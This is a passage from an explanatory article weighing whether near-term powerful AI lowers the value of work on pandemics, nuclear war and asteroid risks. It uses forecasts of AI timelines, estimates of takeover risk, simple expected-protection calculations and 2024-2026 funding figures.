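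The even split therefore rests on the modellers' guesses about mechanisms and recovery. The starting forecast also concerned AI failures, which hardly describes a terrorist using a chatbot that works perfectly. And a war can be "AI-related" without AI having caused it. In the earlier example, AI might play some part in every pandemic that made up the 3 percent risk, but it added only one of those three percentage points.

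### Are the numbers too soft for this arithmetic?

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures are not based on data and that expressing a guess as a percentage makes it seem scientific. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who collect such forecasts, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

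The wording of a question can change the answer. In a public survey connected with the tournament, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this.

These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 10.6 points, and combining several guesses doesn't make them more accurate. But anyone who believes that AI makes the world safer or more dangerous overall has already weighed takeover against pandemics and war, if only vaguely. Writing the numbers down exposes double counting and shows which disagreements affect the conclusion.

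The widest disagreement is about takeover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The table replaces the earlier example's 10 percent takeover risk with these figures, although they may already include some indirect effects.

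| Risk of AI takeover | AI's effect if pandemic risk rises from 2% to 3% | AI's effect if pandemic risk falls from 2% to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Adds 1.1 points | Removes 0.4 points |
| 10% | Adds 10.6 points | Adds 9.3 points |
| 20% | Adds 20.2 points | Adds 19.0 points |

The worried group thinks AI greatly raises total risk, whatever its effect on pandemics. The sceptics' view of whether AI makes humanity safer depends on that effect, so they have the most to learn from research on AI's indirect effects.

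## If powerful AI is near, is work on other risks worth less?

Projects to prevent pandemics, nuclear war or asteroid impacts often take years to start working, and much of their value comes from the decades of protection that follow. Transformative AI could arrive during that time. It might remove the danger if it went well, or leave nobody to protect if it went badly, and in either case any protection the project would have provided after that would be worth nothing.

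Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* examines this argument and the related argument that AI will change the world so much that people should save their resources and make new plans afterwards. AI may also make the same work much faster. If AI systems available in two years could do a three-year research project in a month, a team that waited for them would finish before a team that started today.

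These arguments get stronger as AI gets nearer. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 40 percent chance of happening within 50 years, but only about a 5 percent chance within five years.

### Forecasts from 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades about when powerful AI will arrive. Among those who expect it soonest, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that AI systems that could replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

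The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In its April to May survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

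The different definitions don't explain the gap, because Lifland and colleagues expect the harder milestone sooner than the panel expects the easier one. Their AI has to beat the top experts at virtually everything, while the panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on most non-physical tasks.

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) falls in between. According to a note added in 2026, AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but neither is more than 50% likely.

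Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But the shortest forecasts are unstable. In August, the most bullish member of Lifland's team gave only a 50 percent chance that the AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The team changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, and warned that its hurried analysis might contain errors. Anyone planning a career therefore has to allow for powerful AI arriving in 2028 or not until 2050.

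### How many years of protection are left?

Without advanced AI, a project that protects people from year 5 until year 100 provides 95 years of protection. Suppose instead that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, that the average wait is 10 years, and that AI removes the risk as soon as it arrives. There is a 61 percent chance that AI will not have arrived by year 5, and if it hasn't, the average further wait is still 10 years. The project's expected protection therefore falls from 95 years to about 6 (0.61 × 10).

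Now suppose there is only an even chance that AI ends the need for the project. The expected protection is then halfway between 6 years and 95, or about 50 years. In general,

*expected protection = q × m × (e^(−5/m) − e^(−100/m)) + (1 − q) × 95*

Here *m* is the average wait in years, and *q* is the chance that AI ends the need for the project, by removing the risk or by destroying humanity. The table gives the expected years of protection for three average waits. A wait of 2 years roughly matches Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work, and 50 years roughly matches the expert panel's.

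| Chance that AI ends the need | 2-year wait | 10-year wait | 50-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 6 | 38 |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 44 |
| 50% | 48 | 50 | 67 |
| 10% | 86 | 86 | 89 |

The years of protection the project provides depend more on the chance that AI will end the need for it, by solving the problem or killing everyone, than on when powerful AI arrives. With a 10-year wait, lowering that chance from 100 to 50 percent adds 44 years of protection. If the chance is 50 percent, shortening the average wait from 50 years to 2 removes only 19 years. The arrival date matters a great deal only to someone who is almost certain that AI will end the need for the project.

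Such certainty is hard to justify. Rethink Priorities lists five premises for the claim that aligned AI would keep risk low. Even if each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only 59 percent. For most people, the possibility of an AI catastrophe doesn't justify that certainty either. Someone who puts it at 10 percent should still expect humanity to survive in the other 90 percent of cases.

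After AI arrives, removing a risk may also take time, because people have to build factories or change laws. If that took 10 years, expected protection in the original example would rise from 6 years to 15, even if AI were certain to remove the risk eventually.

There is also a historical reason for caution. Rethink Priorities notes that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would die out, return to barbarism or unite under a world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy remained important.

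### Could AI work still matter more?

A project's value depends on how long a future it protects, not just on how many years it works. If AI will later end the other existential risks, surviving until then gives humanity a long future. By Thorstad's arithmetic, the same cut in one century's existential risk is worth about 200 times as much if the risk then falls from 20 percent to 0.1 percent per century as it is if the risk stays at 20 percent. A project that works for 6 years before such a fall could therefore be worth more than one that works for 95 years without it. Preventing a smaller disaster does not become more valuable in this way.

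That argument shows why work on other risks may still be worth doing, but not that it is better than work on AI. Removing a percentage point of AI risk would protect the same long future. A reader commenting on Rethink Priorities' article objected that AI work might be more important whether or not AI makes work on other risks less valuable.

Ord's estimates partly support that objection. If nuclear war carries an existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, spread evenly, then eliminating it for the next decade would remove 0.01 percentage points of risk. Reducing the 10 percent risk he assigns to AI by a hundredth would remove 0.1 points, ten times as much. Work on engineered pandemics compares better, since eliminating that risk for a decade would remove about 0.33 points on Ord's figures.

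These figures concern the size of the risks, not how much one person can reduce them. A negotiator who knows Russian officials might reduce nuclear risk considerably but contribute little to alignment research. 80,000 Hours still thinks that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

### When AI makes other work more valuable

Some risks may rise before AI can reduce them. The biosecurity experts surveyed earlier thought the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic could rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent once AI matched a top team of virologists. If the risk were five times higher throughout those 6 expected years of protection, the project would prevent as much harm as in 30 years at the old level.

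AI can also make one safeguard more useful by weakening another. An attacker needs both knowledge and materials. Suppose 10 percent of would-be attackers have enough knowledge, 40 percent of those could get the materials, and new controls would halve that to 20 percent. The controls would stop 2 percent of all would-be attackers. If AI raised the share with enough knowledge to 50 percent, the same controls would stop 10 percent. Rethink Priorities gave a similar example to a reader who doubted that AI could make other work look better. Another reader suggested that AI might cut the value of non-AI work by 50 to 90 percent. Rethink Priorities replied that no general discount would be right, because AI could make some problems worse.

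War or a pandemic could make the arrival of advanced AI more dangerous. Suppose a great-power war would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent, by making governments rush development and stop cooperating. A project that lowered the chance of war from 10 to 9 percent would then reduce AI risk by 0.05 percentage points. If one such war in 100 would itself be an existential catastrophe, the project would reduce the existential risk from war by only 0.01 points. These numbers are invented, and war could instead lower AI risk if it destroyed chip factories and gave alignment researchers more time. But estimates of the value of peace work should include its likely effect on AI risk as well as on nuclear war.

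Speed also matters more when the average wait is shorter. In the original example, a project that started protecting in year 1 would provide about 9 years of expected protection, compared with 2 years for one that started in year 15. With an average wait of 2 years, the later project would provide less than half a day.

Work on other risks is hard to stop and resume later. If funding for vaccine research or arms control disappeared for five years, experienced staff would take other jobs, and few of them would be available in the next crisis. A funder that withholds support while waiting for more information therefore causes the field to lose expertise.

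### Work that AI may soon do

Forethought expects AI to make some current work obsolete soon, and advises people to ask whether a task could wait and be done cheaply later. It suggests automating tasks that are worth doing on a large scale, have clear inputs and outputs, and are ones AI can almost do. Summarising research papers meets these criteria, but persuading a general to accept inspections does not.

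Preparing for automation can be useful work. Specialists can divide their work into standard steps and record examples of good analysis for training future models. They can also look for projects that once needed too much labour, such as contact-tracing apps that give people individual advice about exposure to a disease.

In March 2025, Forethought guessed that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should already focus on protective AI tools, and that the share could later exceed half. It argued that these people could direct large amounts of AI labour, and that many could work in parallel without competing for the attention of a few politicians. No calculation supports the 30 percent figure. The advice does not require everyone to leave their field, since a virologist, for example, could keep working on pandemics by building outbreak-detection software.

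Rethink Priorities suggests a useful test of whether opponents will use AI too. Malaria parasites can't, so AI will mostly help the people fighting malaria. Rival governments negotiating over arms will both use AI, so human effort may still decide the outcome.

### What funders and advisers have done

80,000 Hours made one of the clearest shifts toward AI in April 2025, when it announced that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and continued to list jobs outside AI, but set a higher bar for including those jobs. It still planned to cover biosecurity where AI affects it, and invited others to set up career advice for nuclear work and the rest of biosecurity. It also suggested that people in every field consider projects that produce results sooner.

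Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has expanded its AI work and continued its work on biosecurity. The table lists its commitments, taken from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training for the field | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
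| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

Both have grown at least fivefold in two years. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while others hedge across longer timelines. To draw in new researchers, the funder also gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

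More money may become available. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Governments are also funding work where AI and other risks overlap. Britain put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

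Nuclear work has far less money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of funders received nearly 500 applications and gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8 percent of that amount. Coefficient Giving committed 65 times what the group gave to its own AI portfolio in August 2026 alone. Carnegie separately announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

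AI did not cause the shortage of funding for reducing nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation, once the field's largest private funder, left because it no longer saw a way to meet its goal of eliminating stockpiles of weapons-usable material by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have risen, although a commenter on Rethink Priorities' article thought that funding for non-AI existential risks had fallen dramatically. Anyone deciding where to work should look at each field's funding, because another dollar may achieve more where many good proposals go unfunded.

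### Four kinds of work

**Stockpiles and protective equipment** lose the least value if powerful AI is near. A government can buy masks within a year or two, and they work as soon as people wear them. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists protective equipment, such as reusable rubber respirators, as the first of four parts of its biosecurity plan. Short timelines also make durability less important. Suppose AI ends the risk after an average of 10 years. Respirators available from year 1 that last 20 years would then give 86 percent of the expected protection of respirators that last until year 100. Funders should therefore choose adequate equipment now rather than wait a decade for perfect equipment.

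**Nuclear diplomacy** is harder to judge because some of it is fast and some slow. A new arms-reduction treaty may take many years, but a private channel between officials could help in a crisis next month. Longview Philanthropy pays for such dialogues, and for proposals that governments can use when political conditions suddenly improve. It now gives particular attention to how AI affects deterrence. The 12 projects that the consortium chose include $440,000 for crisis channels and arms control between nuclear rivals. This fast work becomes more valuable if AI makes governments more suspicious of one another, and it depends on personal trust that AI can't easily replace.

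**Asteroid surveys** lose the most value if powerful AI is near. AI does not make impacts more likely, no opponent is trying to defeat our defences, and a superintelligence could probably find dangerous asteroids quickly. On Ord's estimate of impact risk, waiting ten years would add an existential risk of at most about 1 in 10 million. Astronomers should keep using existing telescopes, since the extra cost is small and the science is valuable. An expensive new survey could wait if its only purpose were to prevent extinction, but protecting cities from smaller asteroids is a separate reason to build one.

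**Long-term institution building** depends most on what people believe about AI. A new international agency that needs 15 years to become useful is a poor investment if AI will end the need for it in five. But if AI leaves political conflict unsolved, governments may need that agency even more afterwards, and one started then would still need years of experience to become useful. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* warns that putting off all long-term work has downsides.

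One compromise is to start with work that would soon be useful and could be expanded later. A biosecurity agency could begin by sharing outbreak data between five countries. If powerful AI arrived in three years, those countries would already have better warning of outbreaks and officials who knew one another. The agency would have time to add members and inspection powers if AI took 30 years.
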